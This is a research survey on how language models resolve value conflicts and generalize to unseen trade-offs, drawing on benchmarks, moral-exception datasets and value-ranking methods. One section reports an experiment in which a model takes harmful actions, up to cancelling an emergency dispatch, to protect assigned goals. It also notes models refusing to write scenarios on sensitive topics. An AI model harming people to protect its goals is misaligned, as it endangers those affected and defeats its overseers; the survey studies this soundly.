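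In *BoardgameQA*, Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested language models on puzzles whose answer could be yes, no or unknown, so guessing would get a third of them right. They varied the chance of a conflict at each step from 0 to 80 percent, and every model did worse as conflicts became more likely. One small model beat chance with few or no conflicts but fell to about chance when half the steps had one. In earlier studies, models had scored almost perfectly on longer chains of rules without conflicts if they had been trained on such problems.

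The models did slightly better when the higher-priority rule was usually the one that applied, because they could then ignore the lower-priority rule. When the lower-priority rule applies, a model has to check that nothing triggers the higher-priority one. This is like checking the "that's it" premise in Holton's argument about promises. Even when the models gave the right answer, their written proofs were often wrong.

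These models are also out of date, but the puzzles are still in use. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of 23 difficult tasks, includes them and reports that models too often answer "unknown" when the stated priorities settle the question.

### Generalizations that allow exceptions

"Birds fly" is a *generic*, a generalization that can be true despite exceptions. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models from 2024 or earlier on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. On the 15 patterns that experts agree about, the models scored between 6 and 97 percent when they answered immediately, with Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring highest. Scores around 80 percent are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "yes" would be right on 12 of the 15 patterns.

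Kirkpatrick and Sterken also varied the wording of the questions. These are the average scores for the simplest pattern:

| Premises | Question | Right answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Can one reasonably infer that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 80.5% |
| Cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Does it follow deductively? | No | 25.1% |
| All cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Does it follow deductively? | Yes | 74.8% |

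The models usually treated the defeasible inference as a strict one. They may have read "cats" as "all cats", confused a reasonable conclusion with a guaranteed one, or tended to say yes. A tendency to say yes cannot fully explain the result, because when the premises stated that a particular bird does not fly, the models correctly declined 87 percent of the time to infer that it does.

Asking the models to reason in writing before answering lowered the scores of those that had been above 75 percent by 11 points on average. In some wrong answers, the models treated an exception as a counterexample to the generic, and in others they required deductive proof. In multiplication, by contrast, GPT-5 did far better when it could reason at length. Kirkpatrick and Sterken did not test models trained to reason at length, though, and both versions of GPT-4o in their study improved with written reasoning.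 The lower scores may therefore have come from how older models reasoned rather than from the nature of defeasible inference.

### Moral rules and their exceptions

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) assembled 148 short stories about three rules: don't cut in line, don't interfere with someone else's property, and don't cannonball into the pool at a summer camp. They systematically varied the details and asked people whether breaking the rule was acceptable. For example, 88 percent would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting in line, but only 5 percent would let a traveller skip a line because her flight leaves in three hours.

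The camp's rule was invented, and the stories gave different reasons for it. In some, the splashing would ruin artwork, and in others, the noise would distract children in the art tent. When the rule was meant to protect the art, only 32 percent would allow a jump by a small child who makes a big splash but no loud noise. Predicting this requires knowing the rule's purpose as well as the rule. Väyrynen's hedged principles require a grasp of why a consideration counts, and the stories test something close to that.

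A model that upheld the rule in every story would agree with most people 61 percent of the time. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, agreed 64 percent of the time, and nearly all of its errors came from upholding a rule that most people would break. Jin and colleagues then had InstructGPT answer questions about the rule's purpose and what was at stake before giving a verdict. Agreement rose only to 66 percent, but the errors became less one-sided, and the score on a measure that penalizes one-sidedness rose from 54 to 64. Random guessing scores 49 on that measure.

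InstructGPT's explanations suggest why it was so rigid. In 79 percent of cases, it quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances. Its verdicts on some stories also seemed to depend on wording. For stories about a bathroom line, the similarity between two texts correlated at 0.90 with the similarity between the verdicts on them, compared with 0.19 across all the stories. Current models are far more capable, so these figures mainly show what can go wrong.

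*What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a much larger dataset of contexts that change how acceptable an action is. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable for revenge. A language model produced 578,000 contexts for 115,000 actions, and people judged 86 percent of a sample valid. The researchers also trained a model much smaller than GPT-4 to produce such contexts. An automatic judge passed 86 percent of the smaller model's contexts and 77 percent of GPT-4's. But the researchers had used the same judge to select the smaller model's training data, and people accepted only 71 percent of that model's contexts. The dataset's labels show whether a context makes an action more or less acceptable, but not by how much.

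Contexts can also interact. In *NORMBANK* (2023), Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues note that it is usually fine for a waiter to drink soda, and fine to drink soda while working, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. They conclude that social norms are "non-compositional and thus unpredictable". The example shows only that norms are not additive, because a model with an interaction term could represent it, as with the two medicines. Ziems and colleagues also report promising results from models that extended norms to new situations using similarities between roles, which suggests that the norms have some pattern.

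### Does failure on strict rules predict failure on values?

A network that can't learn what "thrice" does arguably can't learn when a promise binds either, since it would have to learn the rule about promises and its exceptions. BoardgameQA gives this argument some support, because models did worse when the same kind of puzzle contained more conflicts. But those puzzles have exact answers, and some errors that would make an exact answer wrong can be acceptable in a value judgement.

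Suppose a verdict depends on ten considerations, which together favour stopping to help by 25 units. A model estimates each weight with an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 units. The errors partly cancel, so the total error has a standard deviation of 3√10, or about 9.5, and the model gets the verdict wrong about 0.4 percent of the time. A strict procedure with ten steps, each correct 90 percent of the time, gives a wrong answer about 65 percent of the time if no step repairs an earlier mistake.

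This tolerance disappears in close cases. If the considerations favoured stopping by only 5 units, the same model would be wrong about 30 percent of the time. The tolerance also doesn't help with undercutting. A model that overlooks the threat gives the coerced promise full weight, and if nothing else important is at stake, that error alone reverses the verdict.

Pretraining is another reason to doubt the inference. Lake and Baroni withheld longer commands with "jump" from training, but a language model's pretraining data includes accounts of promises that people kept, broke, regretted and made under threat. Before developers tune the model's values, pretraining may already have covered most of the combinations they would think of.

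But text about values mostly covers ordinary situations, and the objection concerns unfamiliar ones. Jin and colleagues looked for unfamiliar cases, including one in which a stranger offers a man a large sum to paint his neighbour's mailbox blue. A model also learns from text what people would think of an act, which may differ from what the model itself would recommend. It could correctly predict that most people would excuse breaking the appointment and still recommend keeping it. The moral-exception datasets mainly test whether a model can predict people's judgements.

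Failure on a strict task is weak evidence of failure on values unless we know what caused it. A model that drops a digit in a long multiplication may still weigh promises well, but one that confuses who threatened whom will also misjudge a promise made under threat, because it has misread the facts.

### Does success carry over?

The converse inference is more tempting now that models do well on many strict tasks. A model that reliably follows long chains of rules can presumably follow a long moral argument, and such skills do tend to be correlated. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that models' scores on default reasoning correlated with their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (0.57), and with users' ratings of them in conversation (0.72).

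A strict task never requires a model to infer how much one consideration matters relative to another. Even BoardgameQA, which includes conflicts, states the priorities. Two models could get perfect scores on every strict benchmark even if one always puts promises above strangers' needs and the other does the reverse, because both would follow whatever ranking the test supplied. They would differ only in a conflict that came without a ranking.

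*MoReBench* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas and about 23,000 criteria, written by experts in moral philosophy, for good reasoning about them. Another model scored 14 models from 2025 on how many of these criteria their written reasoning met. The correlations between these scores and scores on mathematics, programming, general reasoning and user preference ranged from −0.25 to 0.22. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was known for its results in mathematics and programming, met only 27 percent of the criteria for integrating conflicting considerations, while Qwen3-235B met 65 percent.

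These low correlations are not strong evidence that the abilities are unrelated. All the models were fairly capable, and a narrow range of ability tends to lower a correlation. Kirkpatrick and Sterken's 28 models, by contrast, included some very weak ones. The judge also usually saw only a summary of the closed models' reasoning. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote out more of their thinking and so had more chances to meet a criterion. The study does show that a high mathematics score does not guarantee good moral reasoning.

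### Sorting the findings

The methods used on strict tasks carry over best to the study of values. Lake and Baroni's networks were almost perfect on a random split and failed almost completely on the "jump" split, so what a score meant depended on which cases were held out. The same choice arises with values. Rao and colleagues tested their models on 6,000 held-out actions from the same distribution as the training actions, which is close to a random split. A harder test would withhold a combination, for example by training on fires at campsites and fires near dry grass but never on fires at campsites near dry grass. The stories about lines and pools show that researchers can vary moral features one at a time and compare a model's answers with people's.

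Researchers could test the claim that values need controlled splits by scoring many models on both randomly chosen conflicts and withheld combinations. If a model's score on the first reliably predicted its score on the second, random splits would be about as informative as controlled ones, and the claim would be wrong.

The findings on *coverage and shortcuts* carry over to values as hypotheses. Hupkes and colleagues found that their networks could reverse strings of up to five letters, the longest in training, almost perfectly. One kind of network scored zero on six-letter strings, so it had learned something that matched reversal only on the lengths it had practised. InstructGPT's habit of quoting the rule may be a similar shortcut, since people should follow the rule in most ordinary situations. If developers train a model on thousands of cases where honesty should take priority and a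 handful where it should give way, the PCFG SET results suggest that the model may apply the general rule to both. They do not indicate how many exceptions would be enough, because a pretrained model has already learned a great deal about honesty.

One could test the lesson about coverage by keeping the amount of training fixed while varying the number and variety of exceptions. If a model handled new exceptions equally well however few it had seen, the lesson would not hold for that kind of training. To test for shortcuts, one could reword each story without changing the morally relevant facts, then change those facts while keeping the wording nearly the same. If the model's verdicts followed the facts in both tests, it would not be relying on the wording.

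A model's accuracy on a strict task such as multiplication gives no estimate of how often it will resolve a conflict of values well, partly because the two percentages measure different things. In multiplication, 100 percent is attainable and everyone agrees on what it means. When Ziems and colleagues asked other people to check the norms that their annotators had written, a majority judged only about half of them fully correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in background, such as whether a checker knew a Cambodian New Year custom. If a model reproduced every label exactly, a majority of checkers would still judge only about half of its answers fully correct. In *MoReBench*, the experts' own best essays averaged about 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and essays that argued for opposite conclusions scored about the same.

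Evidence could overturn this claim too. Researchers would need to test a wide range of models on both a strict benchmark and a set of value conflicts whose right resolutions people largely agree on. If the strict scores predicted how well the models resolved the conflicts, even among models of similar general ability, then accuracy on strict tasks would be informative about values. The comparison has to control for general ability because larger models with more training tend to improve at many things at once, which alone could produce a correlation between arithmetic and moral judgement.

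## Novel combinations and novel trade-offs as tests

Every held-out SCAN command has one correct output, but when researchers hold out a conflict between values, training may or may not have determined the right answer. These two kinds of conflict need separate tests, because a model could score perfectly on one kind and get almost any result on the other.

Suppose a company trains an office assistant on conflicts between three values. In some training cases, an employee wants a forged reference, and the right answer is to refuse, because honesty beats helpfulness. In others, someone wants a colleague's home address, and the right answer is again to refuse, because privacy beats helpfulness. No case sets honesty against privacy. If the assistant adds up fixed weights, at least two sets of weights fit everything it has seen. The weights below are for honesty, privacy and helpfulness, in that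 order:

| Case | In training? | Weights 3, 2, 1 | Weights 2, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty against helpfulness | Yes | Honesty, 3 to 1 | Honesty, 2 to 1 |
| Privacy against helpfulness | Yes | Privacy, 2 to 1 | Privacy, 3 to 1 |
| Honesty and privacy against helpfulness | No | Refuse, 5 to 1 | Refuse, 5 to 1 |
| Honesty against privacy | No | Honesty, 3 to 2 | Privacy, 3 to 2 |

In the third row, an employee might ask the assistant to pose as the payroll department to get the colleague's address. This is a *novel combination*, a set of familiar considerations that never appeared together in training but whose verdict follows from cases that did appear. If honesty and privacy each outweigh helpfulness alone, they also outweigh it together, whatever their weights. Averaging, lexical priority, thresholds and diminishing weight all give the same verdict. The verdict could change only if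 honesty and privacy interacted, as heat and rain do for the runner. An assistant that agreed to the trick would have failed to combine two things it had learned, like a network that has learned "jump" and "thrice" but gets "jump thrice" wrong.

For the fourth row, suppose the colleague has told the assistant in confidence that he is having medical treatment. His manager asks the assistant whether he is ill, and says she will take a refusal to answer as a yes. Only a lie will keep his secret. This is a *novel trade-off*, an unseen conflict whose resolution depends on something training did not directly settle, here the relative weight of honesty and privacy. Either choice is consistent with all the assistant's training, so its choice is evidence about how it weighs the two values, but not about how well it learned from the examples.

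More training of the same kind would not help. Even if each of nine values takes priority over helpfulness in thousands of training cases, those cases don't determine which value should take priority in any of the 36 possible conflicts between two of the nine. All 362,880 possible rankings of the nine values fit the data equally well.

### Telling the two apart

The form of a case doesn't always show whether it is a novel combination or a novel trade-off. Suppose training shows that honesty beats helpfulness and that honesty beats politeness. A case that sets helpfulness and politeness together against honesty is a novel trade-off, though it looks like a novel combination, because different weights that fit the training give different results. If honesty weighs 3 and the others weigh 2 each, honesty loses by 4 to 3, but if honesty weighs 5, it wins. An unseen pair of values, on the other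 hand, isn't always a novel trade-off. If training shows that honesty beats helpfulness and helpfulness beats brevity, fixed weights imply that honesty beats brevity.

A more reliable check is whether every set of weights that fits the training verdicts gives the new case the same verdict. For weighted sums, linear programming can find the highest and lowest scores that such weights could give the case. If both scores favour the same side, the training verdicts already determine the answer, and if they favour opposite sides, the case is a novel trade-off.

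The result depends on which rules the researcher allows. If the weight given to each value can change with context, more rules fit the training data, and those rules agree on fewer new cases. A language model may also have learned about a trade-off in pretraining even if it is new to the fine-tuning data, in which case the test partly measures what the model learned in pretraining.

### How a trade-off can be new

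The conflict between honesty and privacy is an *unseen pair*. With many values, most pairs will be unseen. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from 3,307 values and sampled 150,000 of the about 5.5 million possible pairs, which is under 3 percent.

A researcher who fits weights to a finished model's choices faces the same problem, and can test the weights on conflicts left out of the fitting. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* set 14 goals against 18 harms, and withheld either scattered pairs or every conflict involving one particular goal or harm. The second test is harder, and it is possible because the experimenters measured goals and harms separately, by having the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms. If they had estimated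 each goal's effect only from its conflicts with harms, they would have had no estimate for a goal whose conflicts were all withheld.

*Unseen stakes* are stakes outside the range that training covered. Suppose the assistant learned not to tell lies that would save a user one, two or three hours of work. It might value honesty as much as four hours of work, or four hundred, or it might give honesty lexical priority over any amount of time. Testing the assistant with a lie that would save forty hours could distinguish the first possibility from the other two. The goals in the experiment on harmful actions range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, so researchers could fit weights on the lower stakes and test them on the highest.

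An *unseen modifier* cancels or reverses a familiar consideration. If the colleague has already told the whole office about his treatment, the manager's question no longer creates a conflict between honesty and privacy. If he collapses at work and a paramedic asks about his condition, the fact that the information is medical becomes a reason to share it, although it was a reason not to tell his manager. If the modifier never occurred in training, the training data don't constrain the coefficient of its interaction term, so a model that gets such cases right must rely on something else, such as an understanding of why privacy matters.

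### Considerations that training never included

In these examples, the assistant already gives weight to honesty, privacy and helpfulness. A new situation can also raise a consideration that was absent from training, or one that training never distinguished from something else.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong gives the example of an AI whose reward depends on pictures of people. Pictures of smiling people have "happy" written on them, and the others have "sad". When the AI later becomes able to change the text, it produces pictures of unsmiling people labelled "happy". The smile and the word always occurred together in training, so the training data didn't show which of them mattered. The Deep Value Benchmark applies a similar design to language models.

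*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, calls such shifts in features or concepts *model splintering*. Concept extrapolation is the ability to safely extend a concept or goal defined in one context to a more general one.

Armstrong returned to the problem in a series of posts in 2026. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), he divides the ability he wants AIs to have into three parts. An AI has to recognize when its situation has become unfamiliar in a way that matters for its values, work out which features should guide the decision, and then reach a good decision and improve it, partly with outside feedback. He thinks this is harder than extending factual knowledge. Scientists could discard vitalism when they found better explanations, but an AI that is meant to prevent suffering can't discard the concept of suffering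 when its picture of the world changes. It has to work out what the concept now covers, which is a moral choice that can't be settled by observation alone.

The post sets out a research plan but reports no experiment that confirms it. Armstrong says it was a judgement call to treat all these problems as one. But his division suggests a way to score cases where nobody can specify the right verdict in advance. Researchers can check whether the model notices that something new is at stake, and whether it asks a sensible question about it. He also warns that a model may pass a test of unfamiliar cases because its developers added enough data to make them familiar.

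### Building the cases

Writing thousands of conflicts by hand would be slow, so researchers generate them with language models, using methods such as ConflictScope, by Andy Liu and colleagues. The *may research note* on mapping the space of language models' values describes applying ConflictScope to *constraints* (prohibitions on specific behaviour). The researchers take a constraint, such as a ban on white lies, from a published document, and ConflictScope generates user prompts that force a model to choose between following the constraint and prioritizing another value, such as the user's autonomy.

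The researchers also have the model write one response that follows the constraint and one that ignores it, and use these pairs for preference tuning. They keep other prompts for testing. This lets them control which conflicts the model trains on. But if every constraint conflicts only with autonomy, the data have the same gap as the office assistant's training. To fill it, the researchers would have to generate conflicts between two constraints.

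Zhang and colleagues used three language models to write scenarios in which values conflict, but had to drop many attempts because the models refused to write about sensitive topics. The remaining scenarios may therefore underrepresent the conflicts where a mistake would be most serious.

However researchers obtain the cases, they first need to check that the model recognizes each consideration on its own. If the assistant tells the manager about the illness, it may give honesty more weight than privacy, or it may not have noticed that the information was private. To separate these explanations, researchers can add a control case in which a stranger with no need to know asks about the colleague's health and the assistant can decline without lying. If it tells the stranger anyway, its answer to the manager is not evidence of how it weighs honesty against privacy. Cases with a modifier need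 a similar check that the model has understood the modifier.

The order of the options matters too. If the honest answer is always A, a model that always picks A will seem completely committed to honesty. Reversing the order in half the trials reveals this bias by bringing the model's score to 50 percent. The experiment on goals and harms presented each conflict in five wordings and both orders, and averaged the ten results.

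Larger changes in wording can alter the conflict itself. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested ten models on twelve pairs of opposed values, such as power and concern for everyone's welfare. They asked some questions neutrally and others from the perspective of someone with a stake in the outcome. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the prompt supported it, lower when the prompt was neutral, and lowest when the prompt supported the opposing value. The models had been asked to argue for a side, so this may reflect obedience more than a change in what they favour. Either way, researchers should vary such roles separately from the wording, and not average over them as if they were paraphrases.

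The answer options also affect the result. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing two values in the abstract. The models gave one of these answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. A forced choice would have turned those answers into apparent preferences. "It depends" may be the most accurate answer for a trade-off that training didn't settle. But the assistant still has to do something while the manager waits, so a forced choice is also informative. Researchers can ask both ways and report the answers separately.

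### Deciding what counts as correct

If the training verdicts were right, researchers can use them to work out the correct answers for novel combinations. For novel trade-offs, they need another standard, which they should choose before seeing the results. Otherwise they can find a justification for whatever the model did.

One option is a *written priority*, such as a rule in the developer's published document that privacy comes before honesty. Anyone can consult it, but the guidance may be missing, vague or contradictory in the cases where it is needed. Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Any two judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time, and much of the disagreement came from interpreting the same principles differently. In 1.1 percent of randomly chosen scenarios, none of the five models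 got a clear pass. The figure rose to 5.1 percent in the scenarios where their answers differed most. If five very different answers all fail, the document's requirements may conflict, although the models could also share a fault. Even when the rule is clear, if the developer trained the model on the document, the trade-off is no longer new and the test measures whether the model learned the rule.

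A *panel of people* can judge cases that no document covers, but people disagree, and the majority verdict depends on who is on the panel. In the study of twelve value pairs by Zhang and colleagues, three undergraduates and two language models scored how strongly responses expressed particular values. The correlations between pairs of scorers ranged from 0.74 to 0.80. That is good agreement, but the scorers only had to describe the responses. Deciding whether the assistant should lie to the manager is harder. Researchers could keep only the cases on which, say, 80 percent of the panel agree, but this would remove many of the closest trade-offs, where small differences in weight matter most.

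The last option is *consistency with the model's other choices*. If the assistant's other choices imply that it ranks honesty above privacy, it should also choose honesty when the two conflict. With many noisy choices, researchers can use a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value a strength θ and calculates

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

A difference of 2 in strength means that A should win about 88 percent of the time. This standard needs no outside authority, but a model that consistently puts flattery before honesty would satisfy it perfectly. It also assumes that one ranking holds in every context, which holists deny. *brief explorations in llm value rankings* fitted such rankings to the stress-test data and correctly predicted between 62 and 88 percent of held-out comparisons, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model with a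 low figure might be choosing erratically or responding to differences between situations that a single ranking leaves out.

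## Whether trained models' trade-offs can be predicted

Jaipersaud and Creager, in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, used their separate measurements of goals and harms to predict what a model would do when it could protect a goal only by doing harm. The preprint covers one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba released in 2024.

### Adding importance and severity

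The 18 harms range from sending a routine message in a colleague's name to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. The researchers asked the model which loss would be worse for every pair of the 14 goals, and which act would be worse for every pair of harms. They then used a Bradley–Terry fit to give each goal an importance score and each harm a severity score. The order of the scores matched the model's answers for 99 percent of the goal pairs and 98 percent of the harm pairs.

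Next came the 252 conflicts between a goal and a harm, which the model had to settle by answering with a single letter. Before a language model outputs a word, it computes a score for every possible next word. The researchers subtracted the score of the letter for refusing from the score of the letter for doing harm, and called the difference the margin. A margin of 0 means that the two answers are equally likely, and a margin of 2 means an 88 percent chance of harm. The additive model is

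margin = a + b × importance − c × severity,

where only a, b and c come from the conflicts. Suppose that the margin rises by 8 when the goal is to prevent a hundred deaths instead of to avoid ten minutes offline, and the harm is the message in a colleague's name. According to this formula, it must also rise by 8 when the harm is cancelling the emergency dispatch.

The researchers fitted several models to some of the conflicts and tested them on the rest. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the margins that a model explains. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

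| What the model uses | R² on held-out conflicts |
|---|---|
| Importance of the goal | 0.234 |
| Severity of the harm | 0.302 |
| Both, added | 0.558 |
| Both, plus an adjustment for each category of harm | 0.590 |
| Both, plus importance × severity | 0.592 |
| A separate number for each goal and each harm, added | 0.810 |
| The same, plus an interaction | 0.888 |

The importance of the goal and the severity of the harm both mattered, so the model was neither refusing to do harm whatever the goal nor protecting its goal however severe the harm. Together, importance and severity explained about as much as the sum of what each explained alone. The additive model did almost as well on conflicts involving a goal (0.544) or a harm (0.557) it had not been fitted to.

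Some people refuse to trade a human life for money at any price. A model trained not to deceive or coerce anyone might treat those kinds of harm similarly and choose them less often than their severity predicts. But adjusting for the category of harm raised R² only from 0.558 to 0.590, which is evidence against the idea that models refuse whole categories of harm. They could still treat individual harms this way.

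Multiplying importance by severity, which tests whether a goal matters more or less when the harm is severe, improved the predictions just as little. The largest gain came when the researchers replaced the separate measurements with one number for each goal and one for each harm, fitted directly to the conflicts. That model is still additive, because a goal has the same effect whatever the harm. So the simple model fell short mostly because some goals and harms had a different influence in conflicts than the trained model's comparisons of losses or of harms suggested, not because goals and harms interacted. In Tucker's terms, a consideration's default weight was an imperfect guide to its embedded weight.

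The last row of the table shows some interaction between goals and harms too. That model gives each goal and each harm one more number and adds the product of the two to the margin, so the choice of harm can matter more for some goals than for others. This raises R² by 0.078 but takes 63 fitted numbers instead of 31. Neither of the last two models can make predictions for an unseen goal or harm, so Jaipersaud and Creager use them only to measure how much additive structure there is.

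These results support additivity, but the test conditions favor it. Each conflict has one consideration on each side, and none includes a fact that undercuts a consideration, like the threat that cancels a promise. The design could therefore reveal an interaction between a goal and a harm, but not between a consideration and a fact that undercuts it.

The result also depends on the scale of measurement. Raising the margin by 2 can increase the chance of harm from 50 to 88 percent, or only from 98.2 to 99.8 percent, depending on where it starts. Effects that add up perfectly as margins would therefore look like interactions if the researchers had measured probabilities.

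The R² of 0.558 measures how well the formula predicts the margins, not how often it predicts the right verdict. Many margins were so large that a sizeable error would not change the verdict. In these short prompts, the model almost never chose harm in 62 of the 252 conflicts and almost always chose it in 135. A predictable choice is also not necessarily a good one, since the formula would fit just as well if all 135 of those choices were wrong.

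### The same conflict in other settings

The researchers turned 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios that gave all the relevant facts, and again had the model answer with a letter. The new margins were roughly

margin in the scenario = −7.53 + 1.10 × margin in the short prompt.

Because 1.10 is close to 1, the scenario mainly subtracted a constant from each margin, like an extra consideration in favour of refusing. By this formula, a conflict with a margin of 3 in the short prompt goes from a 95 percent chance of harm to about 1 percent, while one with a margin of 10 stays above 95 percent. Someone who knew the short-prompt margins could therefore often tell which conflicts were riskiest, but would badly overestimate how often the model would do harm.

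The formula describes an average. The correlation between the two orderings of the conflicts was 0.69, so adding a story changed the rank of some conflicts. A holist would expect this, although the correlation does not show which details of the stories caused the changes.

The form of the answer also made a large difference. In some versions the model described its next step in a sentence, and in others it had to use a tool by writing a command for software to carry out. The researchers also put the same 94 conflicts into a simulated mailbox, where the model could take several steps.

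| Setting | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Scenario, answer with a letter | 37.5% |
| Scenario, answer with a sentence | 47.8% |
| Scenario, answer with a tool | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, prompt states that only the harmful act protects the goal | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, model must work this out from open messages | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, model must also find the messages | 2.8% |

The rate of harm changed by 26 percentage points depending on whether the model answered in a sentence or with a tool, a difference that has no moral relevance. In 84 percent of the runs in the last row, the model neither did the harm nor refused to, so the low rate there doesn't show that it had become more scrupulous. In the remaining runs, it chose harm roughly one time in six. Another language model classified these runs, and one of the researchers checked 30 of them and agreed with 25 of the labels.

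In a separate experiment with the short prompts, the researchers wrote one of the two letters into the text as if the model had chosen it, then asked the model to act. It took the harmful action about 98 percent of the time after the harmful letter and about 3 percent after the refusing one. This doesn't conflict with the table, where the model acted without a choice already in the text.

*STONIC* (2026) separates different kinds of evidence about a model's values for a similar reason. It covers 5,144 situations, in which a model can rate a single response, choose between two, or write one itself. Averaging the three would hide cases where a model endorses a response in isolation but rejects it in a conflict. *STONIC* also found that the order of the options affected choices in every case that qualified for the test.

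### Telling someone about a bad cake

Instructions can also change the weights themselves. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied the conflict between honesty and kindness with a formula that psychologists had developed for people. Someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The expert privately gives it between one and five stars, and the model chooses what the expert would say from eight options, which are four descriptive words and their negations. The formula gives each option a total utility:

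U = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation

An option is informative if a listener could work out the real rating from it, and kind if it leads the listener to expect a high rating. Self-presentation is how well the option conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to show. The higher an option's total, the more likely the speaker is to choose it.

In the original study, people who wanted to be both informative and kind might call a one-star cake "not amazing", which is true but less hurtful than blunt criticism.

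Murthy and colleagues fitted the weights to answers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. On held-out answers, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights, which are a weak baseline. The held-out answers also came from the same mix of models, instructions and phrasings as the answers used for fitting, so the split was close to random and did not test new combinations.

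Some of the models had instructions to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. The weights changed sensibly and consistently across the three companies' models, but much more than people's did when psychologists gave them the same goals. Models that reasoned before answering also tended to present themselves as more informative. The fitted weights therefore describe a model under particular instructions, and predicting its answers under different instructions requires knowing how those instructions change the weights.

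*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes stricter ways to test such predictions. One keeps all repetitions of a scenario together in either the fitting data or the test data, so that the fitting data can't contain a near-copy of a test case. Another withholds a whole set of questions and removes from the remaining sets any choice with the same payoffs as a withheld one.

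### When priorities depend on context

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, describe a model's trade-offs more permissively. In their *priority graph*, each value or instruction is a point, and an arrow runs from one to another if the model favours the first when the two conflict. Each context has its own graph. The model might favour creativity over factual accuracy when helping a novelist, but accuracy over creativity when helping a researcher. The user, the earlier conversation, the date and information from outside sources can all change the arrows.

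A graph can also contain a cycle, in which honesty beats kindness, kindness beats loyalty, and loyalty beats honesty. No fixed weights can reproduce this, because honesty would have to weigh more than itself.

The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments. Its graphs can describe nearly any pattern of choices, but they predict very little without further restrictions. Ten values form 45 pairs, and if the arrow between each pair can point either way, there are about 35 trillion possible graphs for a single context. Ruling out cycles leaves 3,628,800, one for each ranking of the ten values. Even then, knowing the ranking in one context doesn't help predict the ranking in another unless something connects them, such as the constant shift that the fictional scenarios produced.

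The evidence so far suggests that models' preferences rarely form cycles in simple choices. A single scale fitted almost all of Qwen's comparisons of goals and of harms. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models, all available in June 2026, to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. A model that preferred investment A to B and B to C almost always preferred A to C.

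The strength of these preferences was less stable than their order. Moving an investment to a different place in the list could change how much a model favoured it. So could adding a third investment that was worse than the other two in every respect. Buchanan and Foster note that these shifts affect choices only when two options are nearly equal. Small, irrelevant changes might also alter a model's decision in a close moral trade-off, but this study tested only financial choices and only models that answered without reasoning first.

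### Reading a trade-off inside the network

In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu looked for the structure of value conflicts inside models, not only in their answers. As a network processes text, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. A *readout* is a weighted sum of activations that predicts something about the text, in this case which of two values a response protects.

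The researchers wrote 379 requests that each put two values in conflict, covering sixteen pairs drawn from ten values. In one, a user wants a five-star review of a cousin's café but has never been there, so helpfulness conflicts with honesty. For the main test, the researchers told the model which of the two values to put first, and tried both orders. Another language model then scored how well each response preserved each value.

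To build a readout for an unseen pair, Che and Wu first fitted readouts to other pairs and found the single direction in the activations that these had most in common. They then gave each value a number, λ, chosen so that the differences between values came as close as possible to the readouts they already had. The readout for honesty against privacy is then

(λ for honesty − λ for privacy) × z,

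where z is how far the activations lie along the common direction. This requires no scored examples of honesty conflicting with privacy. The z changes with every request and response, so the formula does not imply that honesty always wins or always loses.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that the readout gives a higher risk score to a random response that violated the instruction than to a random one that followed it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect readout gives 1. They calculated AUROC separately for each order of the two values, so a readout could not succeed just by detecting which value the instruction favoured. Five models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters had average AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.81.

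On conflicts with helpfulness or the user's autonomy, these composed readouts did nearly as well as readouts fitted to the specific pair. They were weaker when both values were protective, such as fairness and privacy. The common direction seems to capture a broad contrast between doing what the user wants and protecting something else. That contrast could be the same for many values, but it would be little help in predicting which of two protective values comes first. The protective conflicts were also harder to score. For the three Qwen models, only 45.6 percent of responses to them clearly favoured one value, compared with 81.2 percent for the original ten pairs, nine of which involve helpfulness or autonomy.

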